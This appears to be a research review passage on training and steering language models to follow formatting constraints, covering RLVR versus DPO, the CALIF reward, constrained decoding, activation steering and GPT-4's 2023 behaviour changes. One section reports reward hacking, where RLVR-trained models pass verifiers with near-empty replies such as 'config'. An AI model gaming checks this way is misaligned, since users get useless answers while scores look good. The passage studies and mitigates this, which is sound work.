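GRPO scored higher in every comparison, by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench, where 1.3 points is about four prompts. It is therefore uncertain whether GRPO's clear advantage on familiar constraints extends to new ones.

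Pairs were hard to make because the five models tended to pass the same easy prompts and fail the same hard ones. Each model satisfied all the constraints on only 6% to 26% of prompts. Reinforcement learning can use any prompt on which the model's own responses differ in reward.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, found a starker difference when they took all the responses from the model being trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 72.64% on IFEval. DPO on 64 responses per prompt left it at 71.53%, and further instruction tuning on the responses that passed left it at 72.09%. Their full reinforcement-learning method reached 83.73%. They attribute the difference to wasted data, since only 20% of the prompts produced both a pass and a failure for DPO to compare. That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also learns nothing from a group in which every response fails.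 The reason for DPO's failure remains unclear. Reinforcement learning keeps drawing new responses as the model improves, which could bring harder prompts within reach, but eight rounds of DPO with new responses each time also left the model at its starting score of 72.64%.

The best starting point is less certain than the best method. In the table above, GRPO did better when it started from a preference-tuned model. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 thinking model, Ettinger and colleagues found that doing DPO first raised the average over many tests from 71.9 to 74.1 but made no real difference to IFEval (82.3 with DPO, 82.8 without).

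### Passing the check with almost no answer

The falling AlpacaEval scores suggest that constraint training can make the answers themselves worse. Yoon and colleagues investigated this by giving current frontier models the IFBench requests with and without their constraints. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each response answered the request on a scale from 1 to 10.

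All the models compared did well on the request alone. Adding the constraint lowered the quality of their responses, most of all for the models that satisfied the most constraints. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that was rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier counted five numbers and passed it, but the judges rated it 2.00.

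A pattern across different companies' models doesn't show that RLVR caused the problem. Olmo 3 allows a closer comparison because its developers released versions from just before RLVR and from after it. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and in each the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

They then ran the training themselves on Tulu 3 8B and two small Qwen3 models, each with thinking mode on and off. They used Pyatkin and colleagues' set of about 95,000 prompts, which have one to five constraints each. Averaged over the five set-ups, RLVR raised constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality fell in all five, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

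Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. After RLVR, the model listed the four words with "!?!?" before each one, without defining them. Another prompt asked what a Python function does, without repeating any word more than five times, and the trained model's entire response was "config". Both responses passed the automatic check but scored 1 out of 10.

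The damage was worst for constraints on individual words, where constraint satisfaction also improved most. Responses to these prompts became much shorter. This makes sense, because a short response has fewer words that could break a rule, and leaving out content doesn't lower the reward.

### What the verifier reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what is missing from the reward. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is:

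P(y | x, c) = P(c | x, y) × P(y | x) / P(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best. The best response is the one that maximises:

log P(c | x, y) + log P(y | x)

The first term depends on whether the response satisfies the constraints, which the verifiers measure. The second depends on how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without constraints, which the verifier reward leaves out. For the Python question, the response "config" scores perfectly on the first term, because a one-word response can't use a word more than five times, but very poorly on the second, because an explanation of a function is very unlikely to be that one word.

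An obvious fix is to add the second term to the reward. Yoon and colleagues measure it with a frozen copy of the model from before RLVR, as the average log-probability of each token in the response:

ℓ(y) = (1/T) × Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens, and a value of ℓ closer to zero means the text is more predictable. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write long, repetitive text when it was given a bonus that grew with ℓ. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, even lower than with the verifiers alone.

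Averaging the log-probability over tokens probably contributed to this. The average rises whenever the next token is more predictable than the ones before it, and once a model has repeated a phrase a few times, another repetition is very predictable. Bayes' rule instead uses the total log-probability, which falls with every extra token. Switching to the total would create the opposite problem, because it favours very short responses.

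### A reward with three regions

Their solution, called CALIF, rewards a response for being about as predictable as a normal answer, but not for being more predictable than that. Before training starts, the original model writes two reference responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. Let ℓ₀ be the value of ℓ for the first response and ℓ₁ the value for the second, both calculated as answers to the request alone. ℓ₀ is usually lower, because constraints make a response less like what the model would naturally write.

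During training, the reward depends on where the new response falls. R is the share of constraints it satisfies, as before:

| Value of ℓ for the new response | Reward | Reward for meeting two of three constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | R | 0.67 |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | R + 0.1, if R is above 0 | 0.77 |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | 0 |

A response in the lowest region looks less like an answer than the model's response before training did, so it gets no bonus. A response in the top region is more predictable than the model's unconstrained answer, which may be a sign of repetition, so it gets 0. If ℓ₀ is above ℓ₁, there is no middle region, and a response gets R up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

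The bonus is too small to ever outweigh a constraint in this training data. A near-empty response that meets all three constraints gets 1.0, while a fuller one that meets two gets 0.77. But GRPO compares responses within a group, so when two responses satisfy equally many constraints, even a 0.1 bonus can shift training towards the fuller one.

Averaged over the five set-ups, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.7 points, to 34.64%, compared with a gain of 18 points for the plain verifier reward. Its response quality was 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51. When a judge compared the two methods' responses directly, CALIF won 78.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

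Results for Qwen3-1.7B with parts of the reward removed show that both limits are necessary:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RLVR | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifiers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |

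Many versions of RLVR already penalize the model for drifting away from the original model. Strengthening this penalty would be a simpler remedy, but when Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the model learned almost nothing, with constraint satisfaction at only 23.00%.

On three other benchmarks, where judges score each response against a list of requirements, CALIF beat the original models on 40 of 45 scores, while the plain verifier reward beat them on only 14. But the plain reward did better than CALIF on output format and length in four of the five set-ups, so a developer who cares only about format might prefer it.

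CALIF is limited because predictability isn't the same as quality. A fluent answer with a factual mistake can be very predictable, and CALIF can't detect the mistake. It also assumes that the original model answers the request well, so it can keep a model from getting worse, but there is little reason to expect it to raise a score of 4.5 to 8.

### Using a judge as well

Other researchers protect response quality by adding a second model to the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used one trained on human-style preferences. If a response satisfied at least one constraint, they added 1 to its reward when this model scored it above 7, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. Tulu 3 then scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its 33.5 before constraint training. But it scored only 30 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 with constraint rewards alone, so most of the improvement on unfamiliar constraints disappeared.

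Guo and colleagues reward a response only if it passes every check, including an extra one in which a language model judges whether the response fulfils the intent of the request. To test for shortcuts, they wrote trap prompts that invite them. One asks for a blog title in double angle brackets and gives "<<title>>" as an example of the format. A program detects whether the model copied the example instead of inventing a title. The trap prompts don't affect the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid them specifically. Training with only scripted verifiers produced shortcuts on as many as 65.7% of the trap prompts. They report that the intent check cut the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

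Without the intent check, a model scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high rate of shortcuts. Someone choosing by benchmark score alone would have picked that model.

Yoon and colleagues compared judge rewards with CALIF on two models. Rewards from a stronger judge gave slightly better response quality than CALIF but lower constraint satisfaction. For Tulu 3, quality was 5.43 with the judge and 5.23 with CALIF, while constraint satisfaction was 26.9% and 29.8%. Judge rewards had an advantage on quality because the judge used the same instructions in training as in the final test. CALIF also takes less computation, since it needs no second model and at most one extra calculation per response.

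Olmo 3's developers mixed constraint prompts with maths, code and general chat, and had a judge score the chat responses. In an experiment with the smaller thinking model, training on constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on the mixture gave similar IFEval scores and kept AlpacaEval scores high. Mixing evidently helps but isn't a complete solution, because Yoon and colleagues found that the finished Olmo 3 models, which had this mixed training, gave worse answers to IFBench prompts after RLVR.

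### Do the constraints force a choice?

The worse answers may come from the constraints rather than the training. For example, nobody could write a good summary under IFBench's alphabet rule, so a model that follows it has to give a worse answer. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem unnatural or contrived, because they used only constraints that a program can check.

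This objection is partly right. Yoon and colleagues' judges rated each response against the request alone, so they could mark it down for obeying the constraint. Another IFBench constraint tells the model to output only the sentence stating the constraint and "ignore all other requests". A response that obeys it deserves a very low rating as an answer to the request. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their prompts by hand to avoid cases where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but this looks like such a case. A few prompts like it would lower obedient models' quality ratings however their developers had trained them.

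But unavoidable conflicts can't explain all of the loss. On prompts where a model failed the verifier before RLVR and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that drop may have been necessary to meet the constraints. On prompts where it passed both times, quality still fell by 1.26 points, even though the model could already satisfy those constraints with a better answer. On the Python question, for example, an untrained model's explanation had passed the verifier and scored 7 out of 10. With CALIF, the average change in quality on prompts where the model passed both times was +0.01.

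The loss also appeared outside IFBench. ComplexBench, one of the judge-scored benchmarks, measures how useful and factually correct responses are. Plain RLVR lowered this score in all five set-ups, by 0.7 to 10.2 points.

More natural constraints may avoid much of the problem. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, had a language model list constraints that existing responses already met, then added those constraints to the original requests, so every prompt had at least one ordinary response that satisfied it. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model judged the rest, such as style. Training the instruction-tuned Tulu 3 model this way raised its strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5% and its AlpacaEval score from 7.9 to 22.0. A second model gained 15.7 points on IFEval but lost about 1 on AlpacaEval.

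Constraint training therefore doesn't have to make answers worse. Peng and colleagues used both natural constraints and a judge, so it's unclear which was responsible for the result. The improvement on AlpacaEval also started from a very low score, and the finished Tulu 3 model scored 39.9 on the same test. Training on natural constraints checked only by programs, then measuring response quality, would help separate the two explanations.

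Most constraints that developers asked for in Liu and colleagues' survey, such as valid JSON or a choice from a fixed list, rarely conflict with the request. When a constraint does conflict, the most helpful response may be to explain that it rules out a good answer. An automatic checker would usually reject that explanation, so training only on the checker's result would teach the model not to give it.

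## What changes compliance at generation time

Developers can change how a model generates a reply without retraining it. Thinking mode lets the model reason before it answers, constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the format, and activation steering alters the model's internal state while it writes. Only constrained decoding provides a guarantee, which covers the reply's format but not its content.

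### Room to plan and distance from the constraint

Thinking mode should help most with constraints that depend on the whole reply, such as exact lengths, because it lets a model draft and correct. It also raised ListQA scores far more than tuning did.

But reasoning also puts distance between the constraint and the answer. If a maths problem takes 8,000 tokens of reasoning, an instruction in the prompt to avoid commas is at least 8,000 tokens back when the answer begins. A language model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. The weights sum to 1, so long reasoning tends to leave less weight for the constraint.

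*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much attention the tokens of an answer gave to the words of the constraint. This attention was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering. Some drop is almost inevitable, because attention weights sum to 1 and the reasoning tokens take a share. The stronger evidence is that attention dropped further, on average, when reasoning had made compliance worse. The paper reports this comparison for a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

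In replies read by hand, reasoning often helped with structure, such as wrapping a reply in quotation marks, and with odd rules about wording, such as using exactly 15 capitalised words. It reduced compliance when the model planned the content and overlooked a simple limit, or added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

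### Early evidence that reasoning hurts

When Li and colleagues told 14 models to reason step by step before answering, IFEval scores fell for 13 of them. Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Most of these models had no built-in thinking mode, and the drops were much smaller for those that used one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without thinking and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2%, compared with 83.3% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1.

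The researchers' preferred remedy was a classifier, trained separately for each model, that decides whether the model should reason about a given prompt. It nearly always beat reasoning on every prompt, but for 10 of the 13 models with published scores, it did worse on IFEval than never reasoning. This comparison is rough because they tested the classifier on only half the prompts. Having the model review and revise its answer worked better for some strong models, raising DeepSeek-V3 to 88.3%, but it requires a second pass.

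In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) found stronger signs that reasoning harms compliance. Their benchmark, MathIF, attaches one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in only 50.71% of its replies. Compliance fell as the reasoning got longer, but this doesn't show that length caused the drop, because models also obeyed fewer constraints on harder problems, which presumably take more reasoning.

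Two experiments test the explanation more directly. In the first, adding the word "Wait" each time a small model was about to stop reasoning made it continue, and the more often this was done, the fewer constraints it met. In the second, repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised the share of replies in which Qwen3-32B met every constraint from 43.81% to 59.29%, but lowered its share of correct solutions from 70.00% to 63.81%. The second result fits the idea that the distance between the constraint and the answer matters, though a reminder might help at any distance.

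Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful link between reasoning length and compliance. Both results may be right, since IFEval's requests rarely need the very long reasoning that competition problems do.

### Mixed results in newer models

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, tested widely used models on 57 new prompts in the style of IFEval and 63 conversations in which an early instruction still applied later. Each model answered everything four times. Some of the average scores were:

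| Model | Single prompts, little or no thinking | Single prompts, thinking | Conversations, little or no thinking | Conversations, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.0 | 70.6 | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 67.5 | 64.9 | 89.3 | 86.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 63.2 | 66.7 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.7 | 75.9 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
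| GPT-5, minimal and high effort | 70.2 | 88.6 | 90.9 | 93.7 |

The FlagEval team takes the lower single-prompt scores for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to mean that these models forget instructions slightly more. The evidence is thin, because one prompt is worth 1.75 points and Claude's drop is only two or three prompts. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are much larger. In conversations, thinking lowered the scores of four of the six models, mostly by a few points. When the team read some of the open models' reasoning, the models had usually recalled the early constraint but then failed to apply it in the reply.

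DeepSeek-V3 and R1 differ in training as well as thinking, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) avoided this problem by running IFEval on the same models with thinking on and off, using five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models. The table shows the change in percentage points when thinking was on. "Planning" constraints require counting or coordinating parts of the reply. A single stray word or punctuation mark can break a "precision" constraint.

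| Model | Prompt-level score | Planning constraints | Precision constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, five sizes together | −2.0 | +5.3 | −8.5 |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | +1.7 | +20.1 | −9.6 |
| Hunyuan 4B | +3.3 | +16.0 | −5.3 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 0.0 | +10.6 | −9.2 |
| Hunyuan A13B | +1.5 | +16.1 | −7.4 |

The overall scores barely moved because gains on one kind of constraint offset losses on the other. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in the first row is partly a result of that grouping. The Hunyuan rows are a fairer test because Senthil Kumar kept the groups fixed, and all four models show the same pattern.

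Much of the precision loss occurred because thinking made the final answers longer on average, which left more room for a stray comma. Among pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss was about 2 points instead of 8.5. The thinking scores may also be slightly low, because Senthil Kumar had the models always pick the most probable token, while developers generally recommend more random sampling for reasoning models.

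Senthil Kumar also used a separate model to score how closely the reasoning dealt with each constraint. For planning constraints, the score had almost no correlation with success (about 0.02). Like the FlagEval team's reading of the transcripts, this result suggests that a model can consider a constraint and still fail to follow it, which distance alone doesn't explain.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the strongest models of late 2026. For a small open model, it makes sense to try thinking mode when the reply needs an exact count or a complex structure, and to leave it off when the main risk is a stray comma.

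Turning off a model's thinking mode may not remove the reasoning, because the model can write it in the visible answer. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) treats "produce no visible reasoning" as a constraint and measures separately whether a reply follows an answer-only format and whether it still contains reasoning.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding starts from a precise description of the permitted output. This may be a grammar, which is a set of rules for building valid text, or a schema, which lists the fields of a JSON object and the type of value each can hold. At every step, the software works out which tokens could come next in a valid output and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then rescales the rest so that they sum to 1:

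P′(t) = P(t) / Z for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

Here P(t) is the model's own probability for token t, and Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the output has to be a JSON object, and the model is about to write its first token. It gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "{" a probability of 0.3. Another 0.05 goes to a single token that combines the brace with the quotation mark after it, which is also a valid start. Z is therefore 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35:

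| First token | Model's probability | Allowed? | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| { | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30/0.35 = 0.86 |
| {" | 0.05 | Yes | 0.05/0.35 = 0.14 |
| All others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The constraint forces the reply to begin with a brace, where the model would otherwise probably begin with "Sure" and break the format. The model then continues as it would if it had generated the brace without the constraint. If "{" were the only valid token, its probability would rise from 0.3 to 1. The software can force the field names in the same way, so a model can't write "text" where the program requires "summary".

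### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to a finished output. If the reply reaches its token limit halfway through an object, the result is still broken JSON.

A valid JSON object doesn't have to contain an answer. A developer who asks for a summary of meeting notes could receive {"title": "Summary", "summary": "Sure, I can summarise that."}, which satisfies the schema. Constrained decoding prevents a greeting before the JSON, but it can't prevent a reply inside the JSON that only acknowledges the request.

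Wrong values in valid output can be more dangerous than invalid output, because the program will act on them. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) describes a request for a 30-minute meeting with someone called Leo. The model produced a valid calendar object with the right date, time, person and topic, but with a duration of 180 minutes, which a calendar would have accepted.

A schema can exclude some wrong values. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, distinguish format constraints, which only fix the structure, from validity constraints, which also limit the answer, for example to a whole number from 0 to 999. Neither ensures that the number is correct. A schema also can't enforce requirements such as a reassuring tone or a faithful summary, so the developer has to check those separately.

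### Can blocking tokens make the answer worse?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can't. If Y is a complete permitted output, its probability under constrained decoding is:

P′(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

The Zs are the totals at each of Y's T steps. None can exceed 1, so Y is at least as likely as before. The same is true of the correct answer if the schema allows it. The proof also assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, and that a correct answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

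But blocking tokens one at a time can distort the choice between permitted outputs. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the software checks whether a token is valid now but doesn't account for how the model would naturally continue from it.

For example, suppose an output can begin with token A or token B, and only one valid output starts with each. The model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.1. Left alone, it would finish validly 2% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. If the output that starts with B is the correct one, the chance of getting it depends on the method:

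| Method | Chance of the correct output |
|---|---|
| One attempt without constraints | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Constrained decoding | 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 17% |
| Repeated free attempts until one is valid | 0.09 / (0.01 + 0.09) = 90% |

Constrained decoding beats a single unconstrained attempt, as the proof guarantees, but does much worse than retrying, which would take ten attempts on average. These deliberately extreme numbers show that constrained decoding can both raise the chance of a correct answer and push the model towards a wrong one.

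### The dispute over reasoning

The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that strict formats hurt models on reasoning tasks but could help with classification, where they limit the possible answers. When models answered freely and a second step converted the answer to the required format, most did about as well as with no required format. Kurt disputed the findings in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured-generation software. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the objection was that the constrained and unconstrained tests weren't comparable.

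Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately. They tested six open models on science questions, competition maths and logic puzzles in four formats. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking invalid tokens lowered it by another 1.6, so most of the loss came from the prompt. The loss from blocking tokens doesn't contradict the proof, because Lee and colleagues also gave credit for correct answers in broken formats, which are wrong under the proof's scoring.

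They also tested four commercial models through the providers' own structured-output features. These are the average changes in accuracy with JSON:

| Model | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |

The three newer models lost nothing on average. Enforcing other formats was riskier. GPT-5.4 nano's maths score fell by 59.4 points when the software enforced XML, a notation that marks each field with tags, but by 2.7 points when the researchers just requested it in the prompt. They could enforce only JSON on non-OpenAI models.

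In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found that an output format can still greatly reduce a newer model's accuracy. On hard maths problems, a prompt requesting a long JSON object with several fields of working lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed (89.3% to 88.7%). Fan concludes that a format is harmful when a model has little capacity to spare. This is hard to test because the two models did about equally well without JSON, so those scores didn't show which had capacity to spare.

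Fan attributes most of Haiku's loss to replies that ran out of tokens, which probably also explains why Lee and colleagues saw no loss for the same model. A token limit can't fully explain the loss for GPT-4o mini, which still lost 28 points when Fan gave it four times as many tokens. Even the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of only seven problems out of 133.

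The way a developer requests structure also matters. Fan compared four methods with GPT-4o mini on the hard maths problems:

| Method | Correct answers | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| The provider's JSON mode, without a schema | 51% | 436 |
| A long schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| A forced tool call | 10% | 328 |

The difference between free text and JSON mode could be due to chance. The forced tool call did worst, apparently because the model filled in the arguments immediately and had no space to work out the answer first. When the tool call was optional, the model got 57% right but used the tool in only 8 of 100 replies, so the higher accuracy came from mostly answering without it.

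### A small model with a valid calendar

Ray's results, which look like the strongest case against constrained decoding, show almost no loss for software that needs valid JSON. With three models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing a JSON schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were both usable and correct fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers without enforcement were in broken JSON.

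The calendar test is more worrying. A 1.5-billion-parameter model produced valid JSON every time, with or without schema enforcement. But the share of correct objects fell from 91.5% when the prompt only asked for the object to 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Nearly all of the errors were wrong durations.

This is strange, because blocking tokens shouldn't change an output that already follows the rules. Either the enforced rules must have been narrower than the validity check, or something else differed between the two runs. For example, the software may have required an order of fields or style of spacing that the model wouldn't normally use. Ray's result shows that a developer can lose half of the answers without seeing any parsing errors, but it doesn't show that constraints inherently damage answers.

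Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and required format the same and found that constrained decoding consistently did at least as well as free generation. They tested open models with up to 32 billion parameters, mainly on maths problems and on joining the last letters of several names. Validity constraints, such as requiring exactly four letters, helped most, by up to 17.4%, partly because they contain information about the answer. Schemas that fixed only the structure made less difference.

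### Reason first, format afterwards

Both sides recommend letting the model reason before it has to follow the format. When Fan had models solve the problem in ordinary prose and then write the JSON, Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80% of its lost accuracy and GPT-4o mini about 87%. Lee and colleagues found that either a second pass or thinking mode recovered most of the loss in open models.

Formatting the answer in a second pass requires another call to the model. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) avoid this by letting the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, which starts constrained decoding. In the group's later tests, this added fewer than 15 tokens. A developer can also put a reasoning field before the answer field in the schema, but this was less dependable. On the last-letter task, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% when it reasoned inside the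 JSON, and its scores varied widely between prompts. It averaged 91.6% when it reasoned in prose first and a second model wrote the JSON.

### Steering with a vector

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Activation steering adds another vector to this one to make a behaviour more likely. This requires access to the model's internals, so developers can use it on an open model they run themselves but not on a model they reach through an ordinary commercial interface.

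Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built such vectors from pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contained only a request, such as listing facts about a footballer, and the other added an instruction, such as using JSON. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and averaged the differences over N pairs:

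v = (1/N) × Σᵢ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ⁺ is the activation with the instruction and xᵢ the activation without it. Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to any one of them. Dividing v by its length gives a direction, u. During generation, the researchers replaced the activation x at one layer with:

x + c × u, where c = z − x·u

The term x·u measures how far the activation points in the direction of the instruction, and z is the average of x·u for prompts that contain the instruction. If z is 8 and x·u is 3, then c is 5, which raises x·u to 8. If x·u is already 8, the method adds nothing.

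One steering experiment tested four small models on 163 of IFEval's format prompts. With the instruction removed from the prompt, the models satisfied it about 10% of the time by accident without steering and about 30% of the time with it. The steering vector therefore carried information about the format, but much less than the written instruction, which alone achieved 60–90% compliance. Adding steering to the written instruction noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models.

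In one model, again without the written instruction in the prompt, steering helped a lot with simple rules such as writing in lower case or highlighting part of the text. It was less reliable when the instruction contained a detail that changed from prompt to prompt, such as a particular closing sentence, probably because averaging removes the detail.

Length can be steered by degree. A vector for brevity, added with increasing strength, shortened one movie plot from 324 words to 23.

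The vector for "do not use this word" made the word more likely, apparently because it mainly represented the word itself. To ban a word, the researchers instead built a vector for including it and subtracted that vector.

Steering lowered response quality slightly, by about as much as adding a written instruction did, though a few replies became repetitive or meaningless.

### From tuned models to base models

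Stolfo and colleagues also took vectors from the tuned versions of two Gemma 2 models and added them to the base versions. This improved the base models' compliance, with and without a written instruction. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the tuned model's vectors worked better than the base model's own.

This suggests that tuning keeps much of the base model's internal representation of formats and makes some of it clearer. It fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that a base model needs very little training to start answering requests. But a vector that makes a base model write in lower case doesn't show that the base model could have understood the instruction unaided.

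Later work has mostly tried to build better steering vectors and control their strength. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) reports that the best source for a vector is the moment when a model is about to produce or continue the behaviour, and that text merely containing the behaviour is less reliable. Kutsyk and Zieliński drew a similar distinction between mentioning a behaviour and enacting it.

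*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods with prompting on IFEval's format instructions. Without steering or prompting, models satisfied the instructions 6.8–11.9% of the time, close to the accidental rate in the 2024 study. The paper also reports separate results that exclude instructions requiring a specific value, such as a number of sections, which a single averaged vector can't supply.

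Steering a model too strongly toward an instruction can make its text worse, and the right strength may change during a reply. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) introduces DIRECTER, which acts on the model's stored record of the prompt to give the instruction more influence on what the model writes next. It adjusts the steering strength at every token according to how plausible the resulting text is.

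## Differences between model families and generations

Compliance can also change when a developer switches to another model or the provider updates the current one. Newer models usually follow instructions better, but an update can make a model worse at following a particular format. The first detailed evidence of such a decline came from GPT-4 in 2023.

### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same prompts to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% for an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, and from 74% to 19% for an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" in reply to sensitive questions.

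The fall to 0.5% is less serious than it looks. The June version still put its answer in brackets, but it consistently capitalized the first letter, which the scoring counted as a failure. A verifier that ignored capitalization would probably have found little change, though software that looked for exactly "[yes]" would still have stopped working.

The researchers also tested combinations of three simple edits to a sentence: adding a comma to each word, removing quotation marks and capitalising every letter. In the June version, compliance with each edit alone changed by at most 4 points. But it fell by 24 points when the model had to remove quotation marks and add commas, and by 9.2 points when it had to add commas and capitalise. If success on each edit were independent, the single-edit changes would have lowered compliance with either combination by no more than about 3 points. The June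 version had therefore become worse at combining instructions it could still follow separately. It tended to put a comma after every character instead of every word.

In another test, the models had to solve 50 easy programming problems and output only the code. The share of GPT-4's replies that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in Markdown code-block marks, which the testing program couldn't run. Once the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 70% of the June version's replies passed, compared with 52% of the March version's.

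### Changed format or lost ability?

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a rebuttal to the study's first version, argues that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many people took it to prove. Further training of a base model can change how it presents an answer without removing its ability to find the answer. The rebuttal also points out that the coding test didn't check whether the code was correct, so a model that added helpful formatting lost marks for it.

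The critics also found that a maths test asking whether numbers were prime used only prime numbers, so a model that always said "yes" would get full marks. They then tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the maths test and reported results for code with the extra text removed. On the balanced test, the March version still did much better, scoring 84.0% against 51.1%. Both findings could be right, because the critics had excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised study includes many that are easy to recognise as non-prime, such as even numbers.

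The critics were right that the coding results didn't show a loss of ability, and the revised figures support them. But the June version was much less useful to developers who needed bare code, and the critics acknowledge that such changes can break software. They also confirmed that the June version ignored an instruction to think step by step. Its replies to the prime-number questions averaged 4 characters, down from 638.

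Some scores improved, however. GPT-4's score as a question-answering agent rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, apparently in part because the March version had often broken the format that the agent's software expected. GPT-3.5's ability to follow instructions did not change consistently. The study is therefore better evidence of sharp changes in compliance with particular formats over three months than of a general decline in the models.

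### Scores since 2023

IFEval scores have clearly risen over the long term. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models with the same prompts and scoring, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 61.6%, compared with 95.9% for GPT-5. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 64 models with an average of 84.4% and a top score of 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B. Developers reported all 64 scores for their own models and didn't all use the same version of the score, so small differences in that list mean little.

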